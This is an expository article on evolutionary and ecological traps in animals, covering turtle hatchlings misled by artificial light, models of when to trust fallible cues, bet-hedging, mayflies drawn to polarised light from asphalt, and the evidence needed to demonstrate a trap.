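# Evolutionary traps: how adaptive responses go wrong when cues are new or manipulated

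## What cues do, and what a trap is

An evolutionary trap occurs when an organism responds to something in its surroundings in a way that used to serve it well but now leaves it worse off than another available response would. The idea comes from field ecologists in Canada and the United States, who in the 1970s described birds nesting where their eggs or young were especially likely to die and asked why the birds settled there. Later work extended the idea from habitat choice to feeding, mating, migration and the timing of breeding. Most examples involve recent human changes to the environment, such as artificial light, asphalt roads and introduced plants. Conservation biologists study traps partly because a species can suffer from one even when good habitat is nearby.

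### How a hatchling finds the sea

A female sea turtle buries her eggs in a beach and leaves. About eight weeks later the hatchlings dig upwards and wait just beneath the surface until the sand cools, so they usually come out at night. They must then reach the water before they dry out or a predator finds them. A hatchling cannot test a direction to see whether it survives, but it can see light and shapes. According to *Artificial Lighting and Sea Turtle Hatchling Behavior*, a guide from Florida's state wildlife agency (FWC), hatchlings have an inborn tendency to move in the brightest direction and away from dark silhouettes. On an unlit natural beach this takes them to the sea, because the brightest direction is usually the open sky over the ocean and its reflection in the water, while the dune and its plants form a dark mass on the other side.

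Where there are lamps behind the beach, the same tendency leads hatchlings inland. FWC attributes thousands of hatchling deaths a year in Florida to artificial lighting, though this is a rough figure. Hatchlings that enter the sea near a lighted pier may also linger in the glow, where fish eat them.

Hatchlings find the sea in any phase and position of the moon, so they cannot depend on it, although popular accounts often say that they follow the moon and mistake a lamp for it. Witherington (2022), in *Why Are Lights on the Beach Bad for Sea Turtles?*, explains that the moon and a lamp affect the rest of the view differently. The moon is higher than the seaward horizon, and its light passes through the atmosphere and brightens the other directions too. A lamp looks bright because it is near, but it is too weak to light up the sky around it, so one direction looks far brighter than all the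 others. This also explains why a lamp may do more harm on a dark, moonless night.

The rule that hatchlings crawl towards the brighter horizon is a simplification. *Seafinding By Hatchling Sea Turtles* reports experiments in which loggerhead and green turtle hatchlings faced a dark silhouette in one direction and a difference in brightness in another. They turned away from the silhouette and ignored the brightness. Under infrared light they crawled downhill, but with visible light at night-time levels the loggerheads ignored the slope and the green turtles responded to it only weakly. Hatchlings evidently use several cues and give some priority over others. FWC describes hatchlings near a lamp as ignoring every other visual cue. The two accounts are compatible if the priority depends on how strong each cue is, and a nearby lamp probably produces a contrast that no natural beach does.

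Artificial light also tends to deter adult female turtles from nesting, but much dimmer light seems to be enough to misdirect hatchlings. Many turtles therefore still nest on beaches where their young will crawl the wrong way.

### Cues, outcomes and the rule between them

A *cue* is anything an organism can detect and act on that has tended to predict an outcome it cannot yet observe. The *outcome* is what the response brings about, which in biology means its effect on *fitness*, the organism's success in surviving and reproducing. Robertson and Hutto point out in *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence* (2006) that cues are usually at least one step removed from the reason selection favoured a choice, because the animal cannot always know the consequences when it has to choose. For example, a songbird decides where to settle in spring by the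 look of the vegetation, but natural selection acts on how many of its young leave the nest, which depends on predators, food and weather some weeks later.

The hatchling's crawl is an example of *phenotypic plasticity*, the ability of one genotype (one set of inherited genes) to produce different traits or behaviour in different conditions. Hatchlings crawl east on Florida's Atlantic coast and west on its Gulf coast, without needing a genetic difference to do so. Other plastic responses are slower and alter the body as it grows, and learning is also a form of plasticity. The rule that links the cue to the trait is the *reaction norm*. For the hatchling, it is roughly "head for the brightest low part of the view, away from anything tall and dark".

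Let c be the cue, s the true state of the environment, which the organism cannot observe, and f the reaction norm, so that the response is r = f(c). Fitness, W(r, s), depends on both the response and the state, but the response depends only on the cue. Selection favoured f because it gave a higher average W than rival rules across the combinations of c and s that the organism's ancestors met. The success of f depends on *cue reliability*, the probability that the cue indicates the true state. If c begins to occur with different states, the organism still produces f(c). It is in a trap if another response available to it in the same situation has a higher average W across the states that now accompany c.

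### The definitions

An *evolutionary trap* is a case in which a formerly adaptive response to a cue now gives a worse outcome than an available alternative. If every direction on the beach were equally deadly, the hatchlings would not be in a trap, because no alternative would be better. An alternative is available if the animal could physically do it, even if the animal cannot tell that it is better, which in a trap it usually cannot.

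An *ecological trap* is an evolutionary trap in habitat choice. By this definition, the hatchlings are in an evolutionary trap but not an ecological one, because they are looking for a direction, not a place to live. Ecologists still often use them to introduce both kinds of trap.

Authors differ on how bad the choice has to be to count as a trap. Robertson and Blumstein (2019) keep "evolutionary trap" for the most severe mismatches, where the options with the worst effect on fitness carry the cues that animals associate with the best. Robertson and Hutto call these severe traps, and also count equal-preference traps, in which an animal takes the worse option just as readily as the better one. The wider usage seems preferable, because an animal that cannot tell a good site from a bad one loses fitness through the same kind of failure, though it loses less.

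Animals can also make the opposite error. In a *perceptual trap*, they avoid a good option because its cues are unattractive. Michael Patten and Jeffrey Kelly proposed the name in 2010, and their main example was the lesser prairie-chicken, a ground-nesting grouse of the southern Great Plains. Ranchers spray its oak grassland with a herbicide to make more grass for cattle. The spraying thins the shrubs, and hens avoid the treated land. Hens that nested there anyway did about as well as the others, perhaps because the extra grass hid their nests. The birds therefore undervalue the treated land, but a hen that avoids it loses little as long as there is room elsewhere. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* lists errors in both directions, including some that don't involve habitat: animals eat toxic prey such as cane toads, fail to avoid unfamiliar predators, and stay away from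 safe situations that look dangerous.

### Where the term came from

Dwernychuk and Boag (1972) put "ecological trap" in the title of a paper, followed by a question mark. Over three years they studied ducks that nested among gulls on islands in Miquelon Lake, Alberta. The gulls kept other egg-eating birds off the islands, and they estimated that more than 90% of the duck eggs would have hatched if nobody had trapped and handled the ducks. But the ducklings died, most of them in their first week. Their survival fell as the number of gulls rose, reaching zero as the colony approached 500 pairs. Judged by hatching success alone, the islands would have seemed excellent habitat.

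The second founding study is usually cited as Gates and Gysel (1978), but Gates had already reported the fieldwork in his 1976 dissertation, *An Ecological Analysis of Forest Edge Suitability for Avian Populations*. Wildlife managers at the time considered the border between forest and field good for game and birds because more species and more individuals lived there. Gates mapped the nests of 21 songbird species at Rose Lake, Michigan, in 1974 and 1975. More than half of the nests were within 15 metres of the border. The share of eggs that produced a fledgling rose with distance from the border, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Predators caused about 60% of all losses.

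Gates suggested that the border offered all the normal signs of a good site (cover, food, perches for singing) and that the birds were "tricked" into settling there. Loggers had removed about 90% of the forest in that part of Michigan since 1865, so long, narrow, abrupt edges were new in evolutionary terms. He also noted, however, that some of the species, such as cardinals and catbirds, need dense shrubs under an open canopy, which they could find at Rose Lake only near the edge. It is therefore not clear that these species had a better alternative.

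Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002), in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, extended the idea beyond habitat choice. They argued that any behavioural or life-history decision that relies on a cue can go wrong when the cue no longer predicts its usual outcome. They wrote about environments that people had altered suddenly. Robertson and Hutto agree that recent change is the most likely source of traps but do not think it is necessary. If the trap habitat is small compared with the rest of a species' range, selection against using it will be weak, and the trap can last.

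### Three things that look like traps

Any imperfect cue will sometimes lead to a bad result, so an animal that does badly once may still be following the best rule it could have. Bad weather cost the birds at Rose Lake about 8% of their eggs and nestlings, but no feature of a nest site in May predicts a storm in June, so these losses were no sign that the birds' rule had stopped working. Choices have to be compared by their average results. Robertson and Hutto add that a choice that lowers survival in the short term can still be beneficial over a longer period, because the features of a successful nest site vary from year to year. They also reviewed a case in which butterflies laid their eggs on a new host plant in logged forest, where an early frost then killed the plants. This is a trap if such frosts are common enough to outweigh the good years and bad luck if they are rare, and one season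 of fieldwork is not enough to tell which.

A *sink* can also look like a trap. It is a habitat where deaths outnumber births, so only arrivals from elsewhere keep it occupied. Animals often live in a sink because the better places are full. One study in the trap literature concerned young geese on farmland with poor food, but older geese had driven them out of the native habitat, so they had not mistaken the farmland for a better place. Traps and sinks differ in preference, which Robertson and Hutto define as the likelihood that an animal picks an option when others are also available. A count of animals does not measure preference, and watching how a habitat fills gives better evidence. Signs that animals prefer the poor habitat are that the first migrants to arrive settle there, dominant animals hold it, and the same individuals return each year. If it fills only in years when the population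 is large, it is taking the overflow from better habitat. None of these signs is conclusive by itself (early arrivals may be older birds with a different strategy), and a controlled choice experiment gives stronger evidence where one is possible.

Few published studies meet this requirement. Robertson and Hutto found 45 papers that claimed to show an ecological trap or that others had cited as showing one. Only eight had a reasonable measure of preference, and only five showed that animals did worse in a habitat they preferred or liked equally well. Another five had put out artificial nests and counted how many predators found, which cannot show what a bird would have chosen. The two founding studies, which gave the field its name, also fail the test and so are only suggestive. The duck study had no measure of preference, and the Michigan songbird study relied on nest density. Robertson and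 Hutto note that many of these studies had set out to answer other questions, so failing the test does not mean the work was poor.

*Evolutionary mismatch*, in the wide sense, covers any trait that suited a past environment but does not suit the present one. It need not involve a cue. A pale moth on a soot-blackened tree trunk is mismatched, but if its genes fix its colour, it has not misread anything. A trap is the special case in which the mismatch lies in how the organism responds to something it detects. The distinction matters in practice because people can often change the cue. For example, turning off lamps visible from a beach during the turtle nesting season removes a misleading cue and costs little or nothing.

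### Behaviour or population

Ecologists have also disagreed about whether to define a trap by its effect on a population or by the behaviour of individuals. In a 2004 review, James Battin treated traps as part of source-sink dynamics, in which productive habitats supply animals to unproductive ones. On that view, a trap is a sink that animals prefer, and its defining feature is that the population living there cannot sustain itself. Robertson and Hutto object that every trap involves the behaviour of individuals, and that an ecological trap is "a behavioral, not a population phenomenon".

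The two definitions classify some cases differently. Suppose that females in one habitat leave 1.5 daughters each on average, those in another leave 1.1, and animals prefer the second. The behavioural definition counts this as a trap because the animals prefer the worse habitat, but the population definition does not, because the population there is still growing. Rose Lake may have been a real instance. Gates remarks, from unpublished data, that the total number of young birds was about the same across the whole area or slightly higher near the edge, because the greater number of nests there made up for the lower success of each nest.

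Battin's definition picks out the traps that conservationists most need to find. But it combines an error with one of its possible effects, population decline, which also depends on other things, such as how much good habitat remains. The behavioural definition separates the two, though it admits some harmless cases and requires evidence about preference that is hard to collect. From here on, "trap" has the behavioural meaning, and whether a trap also causes a population to decline has to be measured separately.

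## Why selection favours trusting a fallible cue

An animal gains from following a fallible cue if doing so gives better results than ignoring it. The cue that leads an animal into a trap may therefore often have misled its ancestors, although they did well by following it.

### How reliable a cue has to be

Suppose that an organism will live in a warm or a cold environment, and that the two are equally likely. It can develop a phenotype (a set of traits) that suits warmth, one that suits cold, or a generalist phenotype that does fairly well in both. A specialist has a fitness of 1.0 in the environment that matches it and 0.4 in the other. The generalist has a fitness of 0.75 in either. Before it develops, the organism detects a cue that indicates the true environment with probability r, the cue's reliability. If it follows the cue, its average fitness is

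r × 1.0 + (1 − r) × 0.4 = 0.4 + 0.6r

Followers have higher average fitness than generalists, who average 0.75, when the probability that the cue is right (r) is greater than about 0.58. Even a cue that is wrong two times in five is therefore worth following. At r = 0.9, followers average 0.94, about a quarter more than generalists, so selection strongly favours following the cue although one follower in ten develops the wrong phenotype.

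If the environment changes and the cue becomes less reliable, the organisms will at first keep following it. At r = 0.5 the cue carries no information, and followers average 0.70. A generalist would do better, so they are in a trap, though a mild one. At r = 0.1 the cue usually indicates the wrong environment, and followers average 0.46, less than the 0.70 they would get by picking a specialist phenotype at random. The cue is still informative, and an organism that reversed its response would average 0.94. But selection has had no time to produce the reversed rule, and an organism that develops only once cannot learn it from experience.

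The most dangerous cues are those that used to work well. If such a cue had been right only half the time in the past, generalists would have replaced the organisms that followed it, and no organisms would have depended on it when it failed.

A cue is also less useful when one environment is much more common than the other. If we ignore the generalist and the warm environment occurs with probability p > 0.5, an organism that always develops the warm phenotype averages 0.4 + 0.6p. One that follows the cue averages 0.4 + 0.6r, so following is better only if r is greater than p. A cue that is right 80% of the time therefore helps if the two environments are equally common, but not if one of them occurs 90% of the time.

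This comparison is the core of the "flag model", which Dunlap and Stephens tested in 2009. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* summarises the model as saying that organisms should use cues mainly when the cues are reliable and the best behaviour would otherwise be uncertain. Dunlap and Stephens kept populations of fruit flies for 30 generations and varied both how reliable a fly's experience was and how predictable the best action was. Some combinations favoured learning and others selected against it, as the model predicts. In *Adaptive explanations for sensitive windows in development*, Fawcett and Frankenhuis (2015) apply the same logic to plasticity in general and conclude that a fixed phenotype does better unless uncertainty is high and the cues are informative.

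The flag model also helps explain why some animals ignore cues that would now help them. On islands without predators, the best behaviour was always the same, and many island animals do not react to signs of a predator. Some birds evolved where a warm winter did not predict an early spring. They time their breeding by day length and ignore winter temperature, even where it has since become informative.

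### Evolved priors

This reasoning applies even if an organism calculates nothing. If 90% of its ancestors lived in the warm environment, selection will have favoured individuals that develop as if they began with a 90% expectation of warmth. This starting expectation is an evolved *prior*. Bayes' rule gives the best way to revise it as cues arrive. A cue that supports warmth multiplies the odds of warmth by r/(1 − r), and a cue that contradicts it divides them by the same factor.

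*The evolution of reversible plasticity in stable environments* (Walasek, Panchanathan and Frankenhuis, 2025) applies this to organisms that build their bodies step by step. In the model, each organism disperses at birth to a patch that is either dangerous or safe and stays that way for life. The organism cannot observe which. In each period of development it receives one free cue, updates its estimate of whether the patch is dangerous, and takes one action. It can add to a phenotype that suits danger (such as armour), add to one that suits safety (such as ornaments that attract mates), undo earlier work on either, or wait. Once development ends, the phenotype that suits the patch raises the organism's fitness and the other lowers it.

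Walasek and colleagues worked out the best policy for priors of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, cue reliabilities of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95, and development lasting 5, 10 or 20 periods. To measure how much the cues mattered at each age, they simulated 10,000 organisms and a clone of each, gave the clones the opposite cues from that age on, and compared the adults.

With a prior of 0.9 and a cue reliability of 0.55, the best policy is to ignore the cues altogether. The prior gives odds of 9 to 1, and each contrary cue divides those odds by only 1.22, so an organism should change its mind only after receiving 11 more contrary cues than supporting ones. Over 20 periods in the less likely kind of patch, it can expect about 11 contrary cues and 9 supporting ones. That surplus of two leaves the odds at 6 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer. At a reliability of 0.75, a surplus of three is enough to change the decision,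 and at 0.95 a single contrary cue is enough.

A strong prior therefore protects an organism from noise. An organism that followed the latest weak cue would be right 55% of the time, while one that kept to its prior would be right 90% of the time. But if the proportions of the two kinds of patch reverse, the organism that keeps to its prior is wrong 90% of the time and goes on ignoring the cues that contradict it. The model assumes that organisms develop as though they knew both the prior and the reliability of the cues. This is reasonable if neither has changed for many generations, but a trap can arise when either one changes.

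An organism can also become too certain within its own lifetime. In nearly all the conditions that Walasek and colleagues examined, cues affected the organism's phenotype most at the start of development and less afterwards. *An evolutionary model of sensitive periods when the reliability of cues varies across ontogeny*, an earlier model of the same kind, shows that this decline comes sooner for some individuals than for others. Those whose first cues all agree stop responding early, and those whose first cues conflict stay plastic for longer. This policy is best on average, but an individual whose early cues happen to be consistently misleading will be among the first to stop responding.

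The ability to undo earlier development offers some protection. Walasek and colleagues found that it often evolves even in patches that never change, because organisms start out uncertain and some begin developing the wrong traits. Previous models had suggested that it evolves mainly where conditions change during an organism's life. When the prior was 0.7 or 0.9, undoing was most common at the middle cue reliability, 0.75. Organisms with poorer cues kept to their priors, and those with better cues seldom needed to revise. The gain in fitness was modest, even though the model imposed no penalty for undoing. An organism that could undo only one step at a time usually gained almost nothing, because it ran out of time.

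### When to treat a cue as a sign of danger

Many decisions are yes-or-no responses to a cue that varies in strength, such as a rustle that may or may not be a predator. Signal detection theory gives the point at which an animal should respond. Let P be the probability of danger given the cue. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, in which the animal flees from nothing and loses feeding time, and M the cost of a miss, in which it fails to flee from a real predator. Fleeing is a mistake only if there is no danger, so its expected cost is (1 − P)F. Staying is a mistake only if there is danger, so its expected cost is PM. The animal should flee when PM is greater than (1 − P)F, which rearranges to

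P > F / (F + M)

If a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm (M = 9, F = 1), the threshold is 0.1. An animal that flees from a cue exactly at this threshold will be wrong nine times out of ten and still be following the best rule. Biologists call this the smoke detector principle, because people likewise put up with alarms set off by burnt toast.

The prior affects P. Trimmer, Ehlman and Sih (2017), in *Predicting behavioural responses to novel organisms*, use a version of the rule that shows how. Let p be the share of occasions on which danger was present in the past, and let L be the number of times more likely the cue is when there is danger than when there is none. The animal should flee when

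L > ((1 − p) / p) × (F / M)

With p = 0.1 and the costs above, the right-hand side is 1, so the animal should flee from anything more typical of danger than of safety. If danger were present on only 1% of occasions, the right-hand side would be 11, and the animal should ignore all but the clearest signs of danger.

In Trimmer and colleagues' main example, the strength of the cue follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 when there is no predator and on 2 when there is one. A threshold of L = 1 falls midway, at a strength of 1. An animal with this threshold flees from about 84% of predators and on about 16% of safe occasions. Because safe occasions are nine times as common, roughly 63% of its flights are false alarms. Any other threshold would leave the animal worse off on average, even though an observer might well think it too nervous.

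### Which histories lead to which mistakes

Prey keep the same threshold for fleeing when an unfamiliar animal arrives, so the rule predicts which prey will make which mistake. Prey whose ancestors met dangerous predators, and lost little by fleeing, will have a low threshold. They are likely to escape from a new predator, but also to waste effort fleeing from harmless newcomers. Prey whose ancestors faced few or mild predators, or lost a lot by interrupting their feeding, will be slow to flee from either.

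A new predator produces only a weak cue if it looks or smells unlike familiar ones. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* gives the example of Australian bush rats, which react more strongly to a new predator the more closely it is related to predators they know. *Enhancing the ecological realism of evolutionary mismatch theory* (Pollack, Munson and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory to animals that can approach, avoid or ignore something, so it also covers failures to use a good new resource.

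Trimmer and colleagues show that over-reacting to possible danger can greatly reduce an animal's reproductive success, even though it may seem the safer error. In their model, an animal gains a unit of energy in each period that it feeds, loses one in each period that it hides, and reproduces when it has saved ten. Predators are present in 10% of periods. They then added harmless animals that look exactly like the predators (wildlife tourists are their main real example) in 22.5% of periods. The prey's reproductive success fell by about 75%. No prey starved, but more died, because they kept hiding until their reserves were low and then had to feed even when a real predator might be near. When the change also halved the number of predators, under some conditions the prey lived longer than before but left fewer young.

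Adjusting the threshold did not help much. Even after the prey in the model evolved the best response to the new conditions, their reproductive success was still more than 60% below the original level, because they still could not tell tourists from predators. The model's numbers are illustrative, but field studies cited by Trimmer and colleagues linked tourism to lower chick survival and lower juvenile body mass in hoatzins, South American birds that attract many tourists.

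Prey that could easily tell safe animals from dangerous ones in their old environment suffer more from harmless lookalikes than prey that often made mistakes there. Ehlman, Trimmer and Sih (2019), in *Prey Responses to Exotic Predators*, found that such prey can also be more vulnerable to real new predators. Good discrimination in the old environment therefore doesn't guarantee good decisions in a new one, and may even predict bad ones.

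The simple threshold treats each decision as the only one the animal will make, which is a serious limitation. Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017), in *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, modelled prey that face the same risk repeatedly while they build up the reserves to reproduce. The usual prediction reversed, and prey in more dangerous places needed a stronger cue before they fled. An animal that hides when predators are rare can make up the lost food later in safety, but if predators are always about, hiding only postpones the risk and leaves the animal hungrier. When the researchers added a constant risk of death from other causes, prey became warier as predators went from rare to fairly common, then bolder as predators became very common. The reversal also depends on the danger persisting, because waiting is the better choice if the danger is likely to pass soon.

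So a dangerous past does not necessarily make animals more fearful. Ehlman and colleagues, who used a similar model, found that a history of abundant or varied predators often reduces the effect of a new predator but sometimes makes it worse. Experiments on fish have also had mixed results. The second of the 2017 papers cites work in which cichlids reacted less strongly to alarm cues after living with a high level of risk. In *Background predation risk induces anxiety-like behaviour and predator neophobia in zebrafish*, however, Thapa, Salahinejad and colleagues (2024) report that background risk made their fish more fearful of unfamiliar predators. These results may be compatible, since an animal could become bolder towards a familiar cue and warier of a new one, but the simple threshold does not predict that.

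### When a lineage does better by hedging

The calculations so far compare average fitness, which is the right measure if errors affect individuals independently. An error that affects a whole generation at once does more harm, because growth multiplies across generations. A lineage that triples in one generation and shrinks to a tenth of that size in the next ends at 0.3 of its original size, although its average fitness is 1.55. Long-run growth depends on the *geometric mean*, which for n generations is the nth root of the product of their fitnesses.

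In this version of the warm-or-cold example, the environment varies between generations and the cue's reliability is 0.65. If each organism receives its own cue, about 65% of followers match their environment in every generation, and the lineage's fitness is 0.79, above the generalist's 0.75. If they all receive the same cue, every follower matches in 65% of generations and none does in the other 35%. The lineage's geometric mean fitness is then 1.0^0.65 × 0.4^0.35, or about 0.73, which is below the generalist's. Sharing a cue raises the reliability needed for followers to do better than generalists from 0.58 to about 0.69.

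A mixture does slightly better still in this case. If about a third of the offspring follow the shared cue and the rest develop as generalists, the geometric mean is 0.757. Biologists call this *bet-hedging*. Its advantage grows as mismatches become deadlier. If a mismatch were always fatal, one shared error would wipe out a lineage of pure followers.

Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2013), in *When Unreliable Cues Are Good Enough*, explain hedging with annual desert plants. A seed dies if it germinates before a drought, but a dormant seed can still germinate in a later year. The biologist Dan Cohen showed in the 1960s that if no seedling survives a drought, the best fraction of seeds to germinate equals the probability of a good year. Suppose that a good year follows 80% of germination seasons with plentiful rain and 40% of those with poor rain. Then 80% of the seeds should germinate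 when rain is plentiful and 40% when it is poor.

This assumes that every seed receives the same rain, but desert rain is patchy. Suppose that 80% of seeds get good rain in a good germination season, and 40% do in a poor one. If each seed germinates only when its own patch gets good rain, the lineage achieves exactly the right fractions. Each seed seems to overreact, because the chance of a good year is only two-thirds after good rain and still one-half after poor rain, yet all seeds germinate in the first case and none in the second. But the patchiness of the rain spreads the lineage's bets, so the seeds don't need any internal randomness to do it.

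Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues prove more generally that variation in the cue between individuals reduces what each individual can predict, but does not reduce the cue's value to the lineage as long as the variation is not too large. In one of their examples, the conditions shared by a whole generation carry 0.189 bits of information about the coming environment (the result of a fair coin toss is one bit), while each individual's cue carries only 0.066 bits. The lineage still grows as fast as it would if every member could observe the shared conditions directly. Seeing many individuals respond wrongly to a cue therefore does not show that the response is a bad one.

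Whether it is best to follow a cue, compromise or hedge also depends on how strongly selection acts against a poor match. Xue, Sartori and Leibler (2019), in *Geometry of Environment-to-Phenotype Mapping*, searched numerically for the response to a cue that maximised long-run growth. When cues were accurate, the best response was to follow them. When cues were noisy and selection was weak, the best response was to produce a single intermediate phenotype. When cues were noisy and selection was strong, that phenotype did badly in every environment, and the best response used the noise in the cue to randomise development, so that different individuals developed different specialised phenotypes.

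Shared errors can prevent a useful response from evolving. Draghi (2023), in *Bet-hedging via dispersal aids the evolution of plastic responses to unreliable cues*, points out that following an informative cue can be harmful if a whole generation makes the same mistake, which makes it hard for selection to establish a response to a moderately reliable cue. In Draghi's model, dispersal among populations helps such responses evolve.

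Hedging also limits the damage when a cue fails permanently, because part of the lineage was not relying on it. But the amount of hedging that selection maintains depends on how often the cue misled whole generations in the past. If plentiful rain had always preceded a good year, selection would have favoured every seed germinating after it, and the first drought to follow such rain would kill them all.

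## Three ways a cue comes apart from its outcome

A cue can stop predicting its usual outcome because the cue changes, the outcome changes, or both change together. Robertson and Hutto built their model of ecological traps on these possibilities. The model gives each habitat an attractiveness (how likely an animal is to settle there, given its cues) and a suitability (how well the animal then survives and breeds). In a stable environment, selection tends to keep the more suitable habitats more attractive. A trap can arise when some change disrupts this match between attractiveness and suitability.

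### Changing the cue, the outcome or both

Robertson and Hutto illustrate a change in the cue with an imagined animal that judges habitats by shrub density. Habitat Y has dense shrubs and is good for breeding, while habitat X has sparse shrubs and is poor. A restoration project plants shrubs in X until it looks like Y, but does not supply the other things that made Y good for breeding. The animal is now equally likely to settle in either habitat, which is an equal-preference trap. If the project plants so many shrubs that X looks better than Y, the animal prefers X, which is a severe trap.

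The outcome can also get worse while the cue stays the same. Suppose an insect-eating bird settles in spring where the leaves are fresh and green, because such places usually have plenty of insects later. Foresters spray part of the forest with insecticide. The sprayed and unsprayed parts look alike when the birds arrive, so the birds settle in both equally, and those in the sprayed part go short of food. This is again an equal-preference trap. If the spray also makes the leaves glisten and look fresher than usual, the cue improves while the outcome gets worse. The birds then prefer the sprayed part, which makes the trap severe.

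Robertson and Hutto use the plain spraying example only for equal-preference traps, but a worse outcome alone can produce a severe trap. If foresters spray all of the birds' favourite type of forest, and breeding success there falls below that in their second choice, the birds will still prefer the sprayed forest. The kind of trap depends on how the two habitats compare after the change, whatever caused it.

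Severe traps affect more animals than equal-preference traps do. Suppose that pairs raise three young in the good habitat and one in the bad, and that both habitats are equally easy to find. In an equal-preference trap, half the pairs settle in the bad habitat, and the average is two young per pair. In a severe trap, nearly all of them may settle there, and the average falls towards one, even though the good habitat still has room.

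### Supernormal stimuli

A *supernormal stimulus* is an artificial or exaggerated cue that draws a stronger response than the natural one. The extra shrubs in the example above would be one. The best-studied real case involves how insects find water.

Sunlight vibrates in every direction across its path, but much of the light that reflects off smooth water vibrates horizontally and is called horizontally polarised. The effect is strongest at the Brewster angle, which is arctan(n) from the vertical for a material with refractive index n, or about 53° for water. Robertson, Keddy-Hector and colleagues (2018), in *Susceptibility to ecological traps is similar among closely related taxa*, explain that water has always been the main source of such light on land. All known insects that need fresh water to survive or breed can see horizontally polarised light, and for many it may be the only cue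 they use to find water.

The degree of polarisation is the share of reflected light that is polarised. It is higher for smooth, dark surfaces, because dark material absorbs light that would otherwise scatter back and lower that share. Natural water bodies reach about 30–80%, while asphalt, glass buildings, cars and solar panels commonly reach 95–100%.

Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998), in *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?*, reported that mayflies swarm, mate and lay their eggs over roads. The eggs cannot hatch there, so the whole clutch dies. Their field experiments showed that some kinds of asphalt can attract mayflies more strongly than a pond or stream. Robertson and Hutto attribute this to how evenly the road reflects light, with much the same degree and direction of polarisation across its surface. The trap is severe and arose from a change in the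 cues alone, because people added a surface that looks better to mayflies while the stream remained as good as before.

*Why Do Mayflies Lay Eggs on Dry Asphalt Roads?* (Horváth and Varjú, 2004) rejects two other explanations. One is that mayflies use the road as a marker, but they never lay eggs on their markers. The other fails because mayflies often lay eggs on completely dry asphalt.

Mayflies that have already found the right stream can still end up over a road. In *How can Asphalt Roads Extend the Range of In Situ Polarized Light Pollution?*, Egri, Pereszlényi and colleagues (2017) studied the mayfly *Ephemera danica*, whose females swarm over a creek and then fly upstream. Where an asphalt road crosses the creek on a bridge, the females may leave the creek and follow the road.

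The insects' reaction norm helps to explain why they prefer asphalt to water. Natural water did not polarise light by more than about 80%, so selection could not act on how the insects responded to surfaces that polarised it more. Below that level, preferring stronger polarisation may well have been beneficial. *Reflected polarization leads chironomids oviposition habitat selection*, a study of non-biting midges, reports that polarisation is a stable cue and can indicate how much food the water holds for their larvae. There was no selection for an upper limit on the preference, because insects without one would have done just as well.

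Robertson and colleagues tested how widespread this preference is among flies whose larvae live in water. They set out oil-filled trays, in five shades from white to black, beside five tributaries of the Hudson River. The trays polarised about 16%, 28%, 51%, 87% and 99% of the light they reflected, so the darkest two exceeded the natural range. The researchers moved the trays every 20 minutes so that no shade kept the best position. They caught 6,720 flies from 12 families, and all seven families with enough flies to analyse came in greater numbers to the more strongly polarising trays. In two of the seven, biting midges and long-legged flies, the darkest tray caught fewer flies than the next darkest, so their preference may have a limit. The effect of distance from the river varied by family. Black flies favoured the dark trays most strongly close to the water, while biting midges did so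 more at 50 metres than at 5. The flies died in the oil, so the experiment measured only what attracted them.

Dragonflies make a similar mistake with oil. Horváth, Bernáth and Molnár reported in 1998 that dragonflies preferred crude oil to water in multiple-choice experiments. According to Robertson and Hutto, dragonflies go to crude and waste oil even when suitable water is nearby, stick to the surface and die. The lakes of crude oil that formed in Kuwait during the Gulf War trapped insects this way.

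Supernormal stimuli can also mislead animals choosing a mate. In 1983 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described male jewel beetles in Western Australia trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were brown and shiny, with small bumps near the base, and looked rather like the wing cases of a very large female. This seems to be an evolutionary trap, though not an ecological one, but the evidence is observed behaviour and does not include how many matings the males lost. The roads, oil and bottles attracted insects by accident, but pest controllers set such traps deliberately, as Robertson et al. (2017) describe.

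### What a study has to show

Robertson and Hutto set three criteria for demonstrating an ecological trap:

1. Animals prefer one habitat to another, or like both equally.
2. A reasonable measure of individual fitness differs between the habitats.
3. Fitness is lower in the preferred (or equally liked) habitat than in another that is available.

Researchers often fail to meet the first criterion because they use density as a measure of preference, which can be misleading. Suppose a good wood and a poor wood are the same size, and 32 pairs of birds all prefer the good one. The 12 dominant pairs settle there and defend territories so large that no other pairs fit, so the remaining 20 nest in the poor wood. Researchers surveying both woods would find more birds but lower breeding success in the poor one, and might report a trap even though every pair preferred the good wood.

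Of the 45 papers in Robertson and Hutto's review, 18 used density to measure preference. Another six checked whether animals used a habitat more than its availability would predict, but dominant animals can distort this measure in the same way as density. Of the eight papers with a reasonable measure of preference, four used choice experiments, three compared when migratory birds arrived in each habitat, and one looked at the age of territorial males and whether they returned the next year.

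Three of these eight still did not demonstrate a trap. In one of the three, female goldeneyes (a kind of duck) preferred nest sites near the shore and the forest edge, but had no detectable loss of fitness there. A strong preference for an unusual site is therefore not enough to demonstrate a trap.

Five papers met all three criteria, the two insect studies and three studies of birds. Robertson and Hutto call the evidence strong if the study had more than one plot of each habitat type and weak if it had only one. With one plot of each type, a single nearby predator could produce the whole difference in breeding success. By this standard, the evidence was strong for mayflies, dragonflies and indigo buntings, and weak for longspurs and blackcaps. Only the insect studies assigned their treatments at random.

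### The three bird studies

Weldon and Haddad (2005) studied indigo buntings, small songbirds that like open, shrubby ground beside forest. Natural disturbances once created such places, which had relatively few predators. The researchers used experimental clearings, some with a convoluted outline and therefore more edge for their size. The clearings with more edge attracted older males, which were also more likely to return the following year. Buntings that nested in these clearings, or close to an edge in any clearing, raised fewer young, probably because predators also gather at edges. Robertson and Hutto classify this as a severe trap in which the cue and the outcome changed together. The study also provides the evidence of a preference for edges that was missing at Rose Lake.

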